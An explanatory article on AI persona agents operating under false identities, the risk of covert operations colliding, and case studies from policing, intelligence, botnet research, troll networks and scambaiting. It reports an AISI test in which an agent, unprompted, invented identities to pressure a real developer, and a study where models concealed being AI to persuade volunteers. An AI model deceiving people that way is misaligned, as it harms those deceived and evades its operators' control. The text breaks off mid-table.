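# Preventing harmful interactions among AI agents that operate under false identities

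## What persona agents are and how they come to meet

A persona agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent that presents itself to others as a person or party that it is not. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Most use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to start conversations, answer messages and keep their stories consistent over days. Police forces, fraud investigators, researchers, influence operators and criminals all have uses for persona agents. A persona agent's operator is the person or organization that deploys it and is responsible for it. The agent's cover is its false identity and the secrecy that keeps that identity believable.

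Operators with good cover hide their identities from everyone, including other undercover operators on the same forums, dating apps and chat groups. Two of them may eventually meet. If their operations then interfere because at least one does not know what the other is, the encounter is a collision. Deconfliction, a term from military and police usage, means finding out that operations overlap, and warning those involved, before the operations interfere. Human undercover officers can collide too, but a program can keep up dozens of false identities at a time, far more than the few a human officer can manage.

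### Who deploys them

The best documented police system is Overwatch, which the New York company Massive Blue sells to American departments. Most of what the public knows about it comes from 404 Media's April 2025 article *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, which draws on contracts, presentations and internal messages that reporters obtained through public records requests. Massive Blue markets Overwatch as "lifelike virtual agents" that engage criminal networks by text message and on social media. Departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it, and their intended targets ranged from drug and human traffickers to "college protesters".

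According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, Overwatch scans open social media and other channels for possible suspects, then takes on a persona to talk to them. One persona is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen and who speaks the appropriate dialect of Arabic. Another is Jason, a shy, bilingual 14-year-old of Ecuadorian descent. Others include pimps, escorts, and a recruiter for protests.

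Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online*, drawing on reporting in Wired, describes a $360,000 contract signed by Pinal County, Arizona. The contract gave the county round-the-clock monitoring of websites and social media, plus up to 50 AI personas across three categories of investigation. The state's Department of Public Safety paid for it with a grant meant to prevent human trafficking. Criminal Legal News put the cost at nearly half a million dollars, without explaining the difference.

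The county had little to show for that money. After six months the sheriff reported no arrests, though his office was following a lead in an arson case. As of summer 2024, 404 Media knew of no arrests anywhere from Overwatch. This is weak evidence that the product fails, since an undercover tool can produce intelligence long before it produces an arrest, but nobody has published evidence that it works either. The secrecy around it is more relevant to collisions. When a county supervisor asked the chief deputy to explain the program, he said he couldn't go into detail because "it's essentially trade secrets". Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, asked the county for its training materials and other guidance, and his request page, *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, is marked "Rejected". If the officials who oversee the county's budget could not learn what the personas were doing, a police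 force in the next county probably could not either.

The market for police AI personas still exists. *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (WBUR, 2026), an August interview with Koebler, discusses a company that offers them to departments across the country. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026), published in October, describes border police using such personas in the present tense, but it relies on the documents from 2025. It is unclear whether Pinal County has kept its contract.

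Newer police operations often use AI for a persona's picture, while an officer writes the messages. In the case Cole describes, an officer working with a unit in Livonia, Michigan, put an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy on a dating app in September 2026 and wrote the boy's messages. Police arrested a man who contacted the account and drove to meet the boy. In Connecticut, according to *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026), officers use age-regression software to pass as minors. Neither example involves a persona agent in the strict sense, but both are relevant because a persona agent can unknowingly interact with an undercover officer as easily as with another program using a false identity.

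Criminal organisations fall somewhere between the two arrangements. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders of romance-baiting scams, in which a false friend or lover spends weeks winning a victim's trust and then steers the victim into a fraudulent cryptocurrency investment. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The work has three stages: mass outreach, trust-building and taking the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the workforce did scripted chat in the first two stages, but a figure from a single division is only a rough guide to the industry.

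From late 2024 the researchers asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and pasted back the reply, or had the model translate and polish what they had written themselves. Some organisations were trying out model-written greetings and letting one worker answer several victims at once. Nobody described a model that ran the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models. That finding could become outdated quickly, and Gressel and colleagues expected falling prices to push the industry towards full automation. Judging by those interviews, though, a police persona that met a romance scammer would usually have been talking to a person, quite possibly a captive one, who was using a language model to draft messages.

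With an ethics board's approval, the same researchers operated a persona agent themselves. They had 22 volunteers chat over WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, without telling them that one was an LLM agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent got 46% to comply and the human partners 18%. The sample is small, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how agents compare with professional scammers. The more striking results are that the agent passed as human for a week and that a single instruction was enough to make the commercial models behind it conceal that they were AI.

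Some personas may exist without any operator knowing. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access when one of the agents invented several false identities and used them to pressure a real software developer. AISI's *Incident Report* states that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone; the deception arose as the agent pursued its task. AISI had switched off some of the model developers' safeguards for the test, and it could not yet establish how far the agent took the situation to be fictional. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that an agent can create a persona no one authorised, which would not appear on a list of approved operations.

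### Allies, strangers and adversaries

The right outcome when two persona agents meet depends on what their operators would want if they knew about the encounter. Allies, such as two police forces pursuing the same trafficker, would want to know of each other. Each force would gladly change its plans to protect the other's case, provided it could learn of the overlap without revealing its own investigation. Because both sides gain, allies have a reason to join a registry that compares operations, or to adopt a signal that only other members can read.

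Persona agents could meet as strangers whose operators have no stake in each other, for example in public relations. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an agency that used invented publicists, some with AI-generated faces, to pitch stories to journalists. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a site whose bots approached real people for interviews and whose internal dashboard had a button for generating a draft story. An invented publicist could pitch to an invented reporter, and the two could correspond for some time without benefiting anyone, though there is no record of this happening. Neither operator would join a registry for the other's sake, so any measure that helps strangers has to apply generally and require little effort from operators, such as a standard identifier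 for AI agents or a law requiring them to disclose what they are.

Adversaries specifically want to stay hidden from each other, most clearly when a police persona meets a scammer's persona. Any scheme that relies on both being candid will fail here, and one that reveals either to the other does harm. An operator can only limit its own agent, by setting how long it keeps talking, what it may promise, and when a human must review the conversation.

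An agent in the middle of a conversation cannot see which of these relations holds, because that depends on the operators and their purposes, which their cover identities conceal. One party may also be eager to coordinate when the other is not. Dozens of civilian groups in the United States pose as children online and arrange meetings with adults they suspect of seeking sex with minors, according to *As 'child predator hunters' go viral, states grapple with the risks* (Watford, 2026), a Stateline story published in The Daily Chronicle. The groups and the police are after the same people, but some law enforcement officials warn that the groups' tactics can jeopardise criminal investigations (Watford, 2026).

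Those officials fear interference, in which one operation damages another's work. It may scare off the target, spoil evidence or draw attention to a colleague's cover. Sharing a target is enough for interference, even if the two operations never communicate.

A mutual deception spiral can happen only when persona agents talk to each other. Each side's deception prompts more deception, investment or suspicion from the other. Suppose one police force runs Overwatch's shy 14-year-old boy and another runs its pimp. The pimp's operator would see the boy as a possible victim or a way to reach one, while the boy's operator would see the pimp as an offender. If the boy mentioned being lonely, the pimp would have a reason to continue, and the boy's operator would record whatever the pimp offered as evidence. Both forces would then have grounds to put more time into the case, add detail to the cover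 and perhaps assign a detective. Nobody has reported such a case, but nothing in either persona's design would prevent one, so stopping it would depend on someone comparing the two forces' records.

The third harm, wasted effort, is the time and money an operation spends on someone who isn't real. It is the usual harm when strangers meet. Between adversaries, wasting the other side's effort may be the whole purpose, so only one side counts it as a harm. For example, some automated systems pose as victims to keep scammers talking. Even then, the loss may fall on the wrong person, as Gressel and colleagues describe workers in scam compounds who face threats of violence when they miss their quotas.

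### How often chance brings them together

A simple calculation shows how meetings multiply. Suppose that n personas are active among M accounts and that each of them contacts c other accounts at random. For any one persona, n − 1 of the remaining M − 1 accounts are personas, so it can expect c·(n − 1)/(M − 1) of its contacts to land on one. For all of them together, the expected number of persona-to-persona contacts is

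n·c·(n − 1)/(M − 1)

With 10,000 accounts and 50 contacts per persona, 100 personas can expect about 50 contacts with one another, and 200 personas about 199. Doubling the number of personas roughly quadruples these contacts, because twice as many personas are reaching out and each has twice as many others to reach. The growth is hard to see from within any one operation, because the share of its contacts that reach another persona rises only from about 1% to 2%.

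Some of these meetings are harmless in principle, since an operator can keep a list of its own personas and tell them to leave one another alone. Only meetings between different operators need anyone to coordinate. How many there are depends on where the growth comes from, as the same formula gives when each persona counts only the personas of other operators (again with 10,000 accounts and 50 contacts each):

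| Operators and personas | All persona-to-persona contacts | Contacts between different operators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 operators with 50 each | about 50 | 25 |
| 2 operators with 100 each | about 199 | 100 |
| 4 operators with 50 each | about 199 | 150 |

Adding two operators of the same size to the existing two multiplies the number of troublesome meetings by six, whereas giving the same number of extra personas to the existing operators multiplies it by four.

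These figures are illustrative and don't describe any actual platform. They are also sensitive to M. If the same 100 personas were spread among ten million accounts, the expected number of meetings would drop to about 0.05, so there would most likely be none. Chance meetings are therefore not a major concern on a very large platform.

Operators go where their targets are rather than choosing at random, though, and several may have the same targets in mind. If personas fit what operators are looking for and are picked ten times as often as ordinary accounts, the expected number of meetings between 100 personas among 10,000 accounts rises from about 50 to about 455. Platforms may also increase the number by recommending accounts to each other. New Mexico sued Snapchat in 2024 after investigators set up a fake account with AI-generated images of children. According to Cole, the state alleges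 that Snapchat recommended the account to others whose names openly advertised an interest in child abuse. Such a system would match a persona posing as a child with a persona posing as an offender just as readily.

The scammers Gressel and colleagues studied continue to select their targets after the first message. They drop people who rarely reply, keep raising doubts or have little money, and hold on to those who are responsive, eager for connection and not very sceptical. A persona agent with a well-chosen biography can fit that description better than most people. Suppose an operator's agents contact 10,000 accounts, 100 of which are personas, and the operator keeps every persona but only one in twenty of the ordinary people. Personas would make up 1% of first contacts but about one in six of the conversations that last. Counting first contacts therefore greatly understates the time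 at risk.

An operator can make meetings between personas less likely by having its agents only reply to messages, as the account did in the Livonia case, where the suspect wrote first. Two personas that both wait will never meet, though personas that write first can still find those that wait.

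## Cases in which covert operations collided

The documented collisions mostly involve human undercover officers, paid informants, influence operators running fake accounts, and researchers with fairly simple software. None involved a language model holding a conversation. They are still the closest evidence on what happens when persona agents meet, because secrecy around each operation caused the trouble, and persona agents need the same secrecy. The useful details in each case are what the two sides believed, what information would have prevented the collision, who held it, and what harm resulted.

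### Police officers and informants

In November 2017, two crews of undercover officers from neighbouring Detroit precincts fought each other during a raid on a suspected drug house. The 11th Precinct crew had a search warrant, but the 12th Precinct crew had none and had told nobody it would be there, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Body cam video shows fight between 2 groups of undercover Detroit officers*. ClickOnDetroit describes both crews as searching the house, but WXYZ's *Detroit Police Chief* (2017), which draws on statements by the chief, James Craig, reports that the 12th Precinct officers were posing as drug dealers. Charlie LeDuff, a journalist who obtained a seven-minute video of the raid, also describes them as running a sting. That version is more likely, since the chief's statements and the video both support it.

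The 11th Precinct officers did not know that the people they found in the street were police. They jumped out of unmarked cars without clearly identifying themselves, pointed guns at the strangers and ordered them to the ground, so the 12th Precinct officers had little way of knowing who was threatening them. Each crew knew its own plans, so a phone call beforehand would probably have prevented the confrontation. The crews came to blows at the house, leaving one officer with a bruised eye socket and another with a split lip. More than two dozen heavily armed officers took part, and Craig said the raid could have ended in deaths. According to LeDuff, the search found only an elderly woman with a legally registered gun.

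The video also shows why information that arrives during an encounter may come too late. The 12th Precinct officers repeatedly said that they were police, and the others told them to shut up. Real dealers could have shouted the same thing, so the 11th Precinct officers needed an earlier warning or some kind of proof to have a reason to believe it. A warning would have protected only the officers, though. One man from the 12th Precinct demanded to know why the other crew was pointing guns at "regular people" at all, a problem that sharing plans between precincts would not have solved.

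Detroit already had rules for officers working in another precinct. ClickOnDetroit traces them to a drug raid in February 1986 during which officers shot and killed colleagues, but it gives two incompatible accounts. In one, uniformed officers killed two undercover officers. In the other, everyone was in plain clothes. Officer Mark Radden and his partner were carrying out the raid when Officer Jack Buffa and his partner came to the same house because of a reported shooting, and Radden and Buffa died in the exchange of fire. In either account, officers who knew about the raid could have warned the ones who arrived without knowing. The rules that followed depended on crews announcing themselves, and in 2017 one crew did not. The house in the 2017 case stood on the border between the two precincts, where officers may be least likely to realize they are working in another precinct.

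Detroit's crews belonged to a single department and had no good reason to hide from each other, but separate agencies often do. In Operation Fast and Furious, which the Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed in 2012, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives let suspected traffickers buy guns in Arizona, hoping to trace the guns to the leaders of a smuggling network. The agents lost track of many of the guns, and their main targets turned out to be FBI informants. The FBI knew who its informants were, but an agency that protects its informants does not readily identify them to others.

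Sharing information does not always prevent one operation from damaging another. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up a web forum to uncover terrorist plots. American commanders believed that extremists were using it to plan attacks on their troops in Iraq, and in 2008 military specialists dismantled it over the CIA's objections. The CIA and its Saudi partners lost a source of intelligence. Both sides knew whose forum it was, so this was not a collision in the strict sense. Deconfliction could not have given them any new information, and someone still had to decide which operation would give way.

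In Germany, informants undermined the purpose they were meant to serve. Germany has a federal domestic intelligence office, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz (BfV), and 16 state offices that do similar work. In 2001 the federal government and both chambers of parliament asked the Federal Constitutional Court to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party. The court ended the case on 18 March 2003 (*Discontinuation of proceedings regarding the prohibition of the National Democratic Party*, 2003).

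The applications for the ban had quoted NPD members who were working for the intelligence offices, according to the weekly Jungle World. Nearly all of the party's executive committees included informants, usually one or two and sometimes three. A London Review of Books review of a book by Ronen Steinke says that the federal and state offices kept their informants secret from one another, even during the trial. An office could therefore have read a report about a dangerous party official without knowing that another office was paying him. The review raises the possibility that informants made up a majority on some committees without knowing who the others were. Jungle World's figures make that seem doubtful, since three people are a majority only on a committee of five or fewer.

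Each office held only its own list of informants, so no one had a combined list that would have shown which statements to leave out of the applications. The offices had a serious reason to withhold the names, since genuine party activists might take revenge. But the judges could not tell how much of the evidence came from the party and how much from people paid by the state. Three of the seven judges voted against continuing, which stopped the case because continuing required a two-thirds majority.

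The state governments' chamber of parliament applied again in 2012. *Rückenwind vom Staat* (Mense, 2015) reports that this time the court asked for proof that the informants had left the party. Withdrawing them let the state show that its evidence was clean without giving their names to the other side, but the state also lost their reports. The court rejected the second application in 2017 for an unrelated reason, that the party was too weak to achieve its aims.

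### Researchers inside the Storm botnet

A botnet is a network of infected computers, or bots, that someone controls remotely. The Storm botnet, which began spreading through spam emails in early 2007, attracted many research groups because anyone could join the network its bots used to find one another. *Storm*, a 2008 article by Enright, Voelker and colleagues, describes how groups that had infiltrated the botnet ended up measuring and attacking each other. The team's own program, Stormdrain, had been exploring the network from the University of California, San Diego since June 2007.

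Each member of the network chose a 128-bit number as its identifier. Messages also had numbers, and members stored the messages whose numbers were closest to their own. To find a message, a bot asked the members it knew for others whose identifiers were closer to the message's number, then asked those, until it could get no closer. Ordinary bots used this search to find the relay computers that passed on their controllers' orders. The protocol did not check whether a member was really a bot. A researcher could count the members by asking each one for a list of others, adding those to a master list, and repeating until few new ones appeared.

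This method works if nearly everything that answers is a bot, but in Storm, other groups' software was answering too. Some impostors named members that did not exist. Others took identifiers close to an important message's number and sent anyone searching for it in circles, or filled the storage of nearby members with junk so that the real message disappeared. These techniques could stop bots from reaching their controllers, as groups trying to disrupt Storm intended, but they also gave false answers to every other group studying it.

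At first, Stormdrain crashed on malformed addresses within a few minutes of starting. In late 2007, several machines in China sent it so much traffic that it nearly stopped working, and when the team blocked them, the flood resumed from new addresses. Enright and colleagues could not tell whether such attacks came from vigilante researchers, rival spam gangs or someone else.

A mistake by Storm's programmers finally gave the impostors away. The same team explains it in more detail in another 2008 paper, by Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues, in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*. A new bot made its identifier with a random-number generator, which produced each value I from the previous one:

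Iᵢ₊₁ = ((1664525 · Iᵢ + 1013904223) mod 2³²) mod 32767

Here "mod" means the remainder after division. The bot took a starting value from the computer's clock, applied the formula 16 times and kept each result mod 256, which gave 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The formula comes from a well-known textbook generator, except for the final "mod 32767", which Storm's programmers had added. That addition limits the generator to 32,767 values, each of which determines all the values that follow. So real bots could use at most 32,767 different identifiers, out of 2¹²⁸ possible ones.

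The team could check every member against that list. An impostor with a randomly chosen identifier had about one chance in 10³⁴ of being on it. On 4 April 2008 the researchers listed seven other parties in the network, three in the United States and one each in Germany, Iran, Sweden and France. The German party was flooding the network with thousands of fake addresses. The French party used a single identifier and seemed only to be taking samples. One American party had 257 identifiers behind a single internet address. The paper does not identify all seven, so some may not have been researchers.

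Each group knew which members were its own, but the other groups did not, so they spent a great deal of engineering time on filters, and careless groups could get badly wrong results. Kanich and colleagues calculated that counting identifiers over a typical day would give more than 900,000 bots, and counting internet addresses more than 300,000, when the true number was probably under 40,000. Impostors caused only part of this error. Infected computers also changed or shared addresses, for example. Stormdrain added to the confusion by using a new random identifier for every message, so over time it would have looked to other groups like millions of bots. The team pointed out that anyone who inspected Stormdrain's traffic could recognise it, since it did not disguise its internet address. Careless groups might not have checked, however, and the team itself suspected that careless counting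 partly explained the wildly different estimates in the press.

The team found the flaw by luck, and it helped them only while other impostors were unaware of it. Once they had published it, any impostor could choose an identifier from the list. A researcher who ran a genuine copy of Storm on a computer they controlled would have had a valid identifier anyway. Kanich and colleagues also noticed that a criminal could make some bots behave oddly so that researchers would mistake them for other researchers and leave them out of the count.

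Judging members by their behaviour gave mixed results. Until October 2007, Storm shared its network with ordinary file-sharing programs, and the team tried two tests to tell them apart. In a 24-hour sample in which 35% of the members were infected, one test labelled 94% of them as Storm, while the other found a single infected machine. Later tests were much better, and by March 2008 the number of bots that passed them was close to the number with valid identifiers. This suggests that a group can learn to recognise most impostors if it has a reliable way to check its guesses, which few groups had.

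The contest continued even as filters improved. Enright and colleagues observed that as groups learned to detect each other's attacks, others had a reason to use attacks that were harder to detect. People at a security conference joked that Storm would eventually shrink to a handful of real bots, with an army of researchers still fighting to measure them. The contest was close to a mutual deception spiral, though most of the participants presumably shared the goal of understanding or stopping Storm.

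The groups could have avoided much of this by privately exchanging lists of the addresses they were using. Neither paper proposes this. They instead advise researchers to explain how they separate bots from everything else, and to state and test their assumptions. Publishing a list would have been a bad idea, since Storm's operators had already redesigned the network more than once in response to researchers and could have used the list to block them. To exchange lists privately, the groups would first have had to find each other and trust that nobody on the lists was working for Storm's operators.

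### French and Russian accounts in the Central African Republic

In December 2020 Facebook removed several networks of fake accounts that targeted African countries. One had links to individuals associated with the French military, and another to past operations of Yevgeniy Prigozhin, the Russian businessman who founded the Wagner mercenary group and a "troll farm" called the Internet Research Agency. These two networks had been fighting each other in the Central African Republic for most of the year. Before removing the accounts, Facebook gave data on them to Graphika, a company that studies online networks. Graphika's *More-Troll Kombat* (2020) analyzes the fight. Facebook did not attribute the French network to the French government or military as institutions, and Graphika offered no evidence that either was involved.

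The French operators knew from the start that they had a Russian opponent. In October 2019 Facebook exposed an earlier set of Prigozhin's networks in Africa. Within three weeks the French operation posted a video mocking Russian trolls and used a fake account with a photograph of Muhammad Ali to start a Facebook group called "Anti fake news Centrafrique". Between January and March 2020 the Russian operation set up more than 40 new accounts and pages about the Central African Republic. Graphika thinks it was probably replacing what it had lost, rather than reacting to the French.

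At first the French and Russian operations posted in the same Facebook groups, one attacking Russia and the other praising it. Then they began accusing each other of being foreign trolls, often correctly. The main French persona, "Martin Kossipé", showed that one pro-Russian page had a Russian phone number and that an account promoting it had taken its profile picture from a stock-photo agency. A Russian persona posted screenshots to debunk a story about Russian money, but forgot that their timestamps were in Cyrillic.

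The exchange escalated as each side responded to the other with similar content. A Prigozhin mining company had sponsored a children's cartoon in which a Russian bear rescues an African lion from hyenas representing France and the United States. The French operation responded with a cartoon about the Russians who made it, including a drunken manager and an animator who did not know where the Central African Republic was. Graphika found that the two operations grew more alike the longer they fought. This is a clearer spiral of mutual deception than the one in Storm, and the operators knew roughly whom they were facing.

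Each side could know it had an opponent without knowing which accounts belonged to it, and both accused accounts that seem to have had nothing to do with either operation. Russian accounts repeatedly claimed that Corbeau News, a local publication critical of Russia, was fake, and one posed as a former Corbeau journalist who had come to regret working there. A reader in Bangui, the capital, would have had trouble telling these accusations from the accurate ones.

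In the first half of 2020, at least four French accounts became Facebook friends with at least three Russian ones, and accounts on each side shared posts from the other. Graphika suggests that this might have been camouflage, reconnaissance or a joke, but could not determine which.

In May, a Russian persona called "Eric Humez", supposedly an author and journalist, published a long post about Kossipé. Humez wrote that Kossipé had sent him a private message inviting him to write for a group of pan-African journalists. He said he was flattered until he noticed that the group's only enemy was Russia, and he concluded that Kossipé might be a French agent sent to recruit local writers. He also named three accounts as French, two of which were in the network that Facebook later removed.

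If the French operators took Humez for a real journalist, this was a collision in the strict sense, with one false identity trying to recruit another. They may instead have recognised him as fake and been setting a trap. Kossipé may also never have written to him, since the only source for the messages is a fake account whose operators had every reason to invent them. Graphika left the question open. If the French operators were fooled, knowing that Humez did not exist would have prevented the approach. Only the Russian operators were sure of that, and they would have had no reason to tell the French.

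The French operation achieved little. Its anti-fake-news group had 34 followers, and posts by both sides in the shared groups typically received one like or none. The Russian operation had a much larger audience elsewhere, including about 50,000 followers for a page devoted to the country's president, and it spent some $38,000 on advertising across its African campaigns. Nothing in Graphika's account suggests that the French accounts reduced that audience. They did give Facebook another network to remove, and they added to the false accusations against real people. Graphika argued that using fake accounts to expose fake accounts tends to backfire on the operator once someone discovers it, and makes the public more suspicious of everyone online. The first claim fits this case well. The second is plausible, but Graphika did not measure public trust.

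### Fake extremists in German chat groups

German intelligence offices now face an online version of the problem that ended the first NPD case. In September 2022 the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that BfV officers were running false far-right identities on social media and in chat groups. One officer told the newspaper that sharing and liking other people's posts was not enough to make her believable, so she had to make statements of her own. She said that part of her job was to "feed" the scene. An officer from another agency who was watching the same group could record such a post as genuine extremism, or spend weeks trying to win its author's trust.

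Members of parliament from the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party that the BfV had been investigating, asked the federal government whether it could rule out that the BfV, or another department within it, would attribute posts by the BfV's own fake accounts to the extremist groups in its annual report. The government replied in the Bundestag's *Berichte über Fake-Accounts des Bundesamtes für Verfassungsschutz auf Social Media* (2022) that the BfV had suitable organisational precautions to prevent such errors internally. It did not describe them, and it refused to give the number of accounts, even in classified form, because it considered the slightest risk of disclosure too great.

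That answer covers one agency's mistakes about its own accounts. The risk of a collision is greater between agencies. In 2025, an AfD member of the state parliament in Lower Saxony asked how the authorities ensured that undercover officers of the state office, the BfV, the other states and the police did not end up observing each other. The state government replied, in the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Fake-Accounts des Verfassungsschutzes Niedersachsen?* (2025), that it had suitable organisational precautions against misattribution and would not comment on matters that were the responsibility of other states or the federal government. The offices may well share information about their undercover officers, but these answers do not show whether they do, or how an officer in one state would learn that a suspect was an officer from another.

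The number of accounts makes the question more pressing. Berlin's office was using 413 fake accounts in June 2026, and about 70 employees worked on them among other duties, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Fake-Accounts beim Verfassungsschutz Berlin im Jahr 2026* (2026). The office reported 236 in December 2024, and Brandenburg, the surrounding state, later reported 287, as Brussels Signal's *German intelligence agents run hundreds of ‘dubious’ fake accounts on social media* noted. The federal office and the 16 state offices form 136 possible pairs, not counting police forces. Berlin's office most often uses its accounts to watch right-wing extremists, and other offices watch the same people.

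Berlin's government declined to name the smaller platforms on which its office has accounts, because they have so few users that someone could narrow down which accounts belong to the state. Officers are also more likely to meet by chance on these platforms. Lower Saxony argued more broadly that even rough totals from one state could help an opponent who combined them with other states' answers. That argument has some merit, but such secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the precautions work.

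None of these documents describes a case in which two agencies' accounts deceived each other, so the harm this would cause is unknown. Covert accounts could still create legal problems even if they never interact. AfD politicians already claim that officers' posts taint the evidence against their party. To answer that claim in court, the authorities would have to show which posts were written by officers from any agency, much as they had to show in the second NPD case that they had withdrawn their informants.

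### Where better information would have helped

In the collisions between allies, someone already had the missing information, and it was usually limited. The Detroit crews needed only the address and the time, not each other's case files. The intelligence offices needed to know which NPD officials were informants, and the Storm researchers needed to know which computers belonged to other researchers. If operators can list their own people or accounts, comparing the lists can reveal an overlap without anyone sharing what they have learned from their operations.

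The right remedy depends on why nobody made the comparison. Detroit had a procedure, but one crew did not announce itself, and a better-designed system would have helped only if that crew had used it. Police deconfliction registries have the same weakness. The German offices were protecting people who could have come to harm, so they would have needed a way to compare names without disclosing them. The Storm researchers had no common organisation and did not know who all the others were. They could have used a way to recognise colleagues they had never heard of, provided that Storm's operators could not use it too.

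The French and Russian operators would have used more information against each other. A complete list of Russian accounts would have let the French expose them all, and a list of French accounts would have let the Russians do the same. Such lists might have spared some of the bystanders whom both sides accused by mistake, but neither side had shown much concern for them. The dispute over the Saudi forum falls somewhere in between, since the CIA and the military were allies who knew the facts but wanted incompatible things. A shared superior could have settled that dispute, but no one was in a position to do the same for France and Russia.

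These cases are a poor guide to how often collisions happen. Each became public through something like a video of the fight, a court case, a platform's decision to remove accounts, or researchers who wanted to publish. When two agencies discover an overlap in time and one steps aside, nobody has a reason to announce it, so successful coordination is almost certainly more common than the public record suggests. Collisions that neither side noticed may also be more common. If the two Detroit crews had been exchanging messages under false names instead of standing on the same porch, each might have gone on believing it had found a drug dealer.

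## Why two deceiving agents keep each other engaged

Scambaiting means posing as a victim to waste a scammer's time or to learn which accounts the scammer uses. Volunteers have done it by phone and email for years, and researchers and security companies now do it with language models. Scammers use language models too, so one persona agent may be deceiving another, and scambaiting is the best-documented setting in which this may happen.

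Scambaiters most often want to identify a mule account, a bank account through which scammers move stolen money. It often belongs to someone the scammers recruited under false pretences. A bank that learns of a mule account can close it, and the scammers then have to find another.

### Three systems that talked to real scammers

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) describes the largest published deployment, which ran for five months and used ChatGPT to write emails as ten invented victims. The system started 2,638 conversations with addresses that had sent scams, and these conversations produced 18,797 messages, counting both sides. A person checked each of the system's messages before it was sent. For 34 days the reviewers could also edit the messages, but they sent 69% of them unchanged.

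Only 48.7% of the scammers answered the first message. About half of the silent addresses were already dead, so not every silence means a scammer saw through the message. In 466 conversations (17.7% of the total), the scammer gave away a mule account, after an average of 10.3 turns and 7.4 days. The paper gives a rate of 31.7% among conversations in which the scammer replied, but its own counts (466 of 1,285) work out to 36%.

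Successful conversations averaged 23 messages, and unsuccessful ones averaged seven. Some of that gap is expected, since a conversation that ends after two messages has had little chance to produce an account number. The gap still gives operators a reason to keep every conversation going.

*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, a system built at the University of California, San Diego, that waits for scammers to write first. It uses 37 invented personas with accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky, and it moves to WhatsApp when a scammer asks to leave the original platform. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted these personas, and the system talked to 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days. Cryptocurrency addresses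 and payment accounts typically appeared only after 70 or more messages, and in only a few per cent of conversations.

A person approved the first ten exchanges with each new contact and checked in again at least once every ten scammer messages. If a scammer stopped writing, CHATTERBOX stopped too.

*The Imitation Game* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes LURE, a program that used GPT-4 to pose as a curious customer on Telegram. It approached people selling paid video sex chats, a trade that criminals also use for blackmail. Of 53 sellers, 30 gave payment details, eight broke off the conversation and 15 never answered. LURE ended a conversation when it had a payment method, when the seller stopped replying, or when GPT-4 had refused three times to continue. Yao and colleagues count the 30 disclosures as cases in which the model passed for human. That is generous, because a seller has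 good reason to send payment details to anyone who asks about prices, and may never have wondered whether the customer was human.

None of the three teams established how many of the scammers were using AI. One Telegram seller's account opened with a labelled bot and then switched to fluent conversation, and Yao and colleagues couldn't tell whether a person or a language model had taken over. One of CHATTERBOX's contacts sent a Chinese sentence about sincere communication with a request to improve it, apparently meant for a language model. Both cases fit what insiders told Gressel and colleagues about workers who draft their messages with ChatGPT.

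Scammers know that some of their victims are fake. Most CHATTERBOX conversations included questions that tested whether the victim was real, and a fifth included a request for a selfie. For *Beyond the Prank* (2026), Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues interviewed 17 volunteers who bait technical-support scammers, who display fake virus warnings with a phone number to call. Some said that call centres ask for a code shown on the warning, which a caller who found the number elsewhere would not have. One said there are now so many scambaiters that call centres often drop a number within a day.

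### How a scammer's belief changes

A scammer who suspects a trap must either leave and risk losing a real victim, or stay and risk giving a mule account to a scambaiter. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026), published in November, models this choice. Siadati, who also worked on the email deployment, is employed by Cybera, which the paper lists among the companies developing scambaiting agents.

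In the model, a scammer talks to either a genuine victim or a baiter (a scambaiting agent) without knowing which. The scammer knows only what share of contacts are baiters. In the baseline case this share is 30%, so the scammer starts with a 70% belief that the other party is a victim.

The scammer first builds trust, then tells a story (such as a frozen account), then asks for payment, and finally says where to send the money. The scammer can abandon the conversation at any of these stages, and it can also break down at the last one if the scammer has become suspicious.

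Each turn produces a signal about the other party. Green looks like a genuine victim, yellow is ambiguous and red is suspicious. The two types produce the signals with different probabilities:

| Signal | From a victim | From a baiter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 70% | 20% |
| Yellow | 25% | 50% |
| Red | 5% | 30% |

The scammer combines each signal with the previous belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If p is the belief that the other party is a victim, the new belief is

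p′ = P(signal | victim)·p / [P(signal | victim)·p + P(signal | baiter)·(1 − p)]

Suppose that the first signal is yellow. The top of the fraction is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, and the bottom is 0.175 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.325, so the belief falls from 70% to 54%. If the next three signals are green, red and yellow, the belief changes as follows:

| Turn | Signal | Belief that it is a victim | Chance of moving to the next stage |
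|---|---|---|---|
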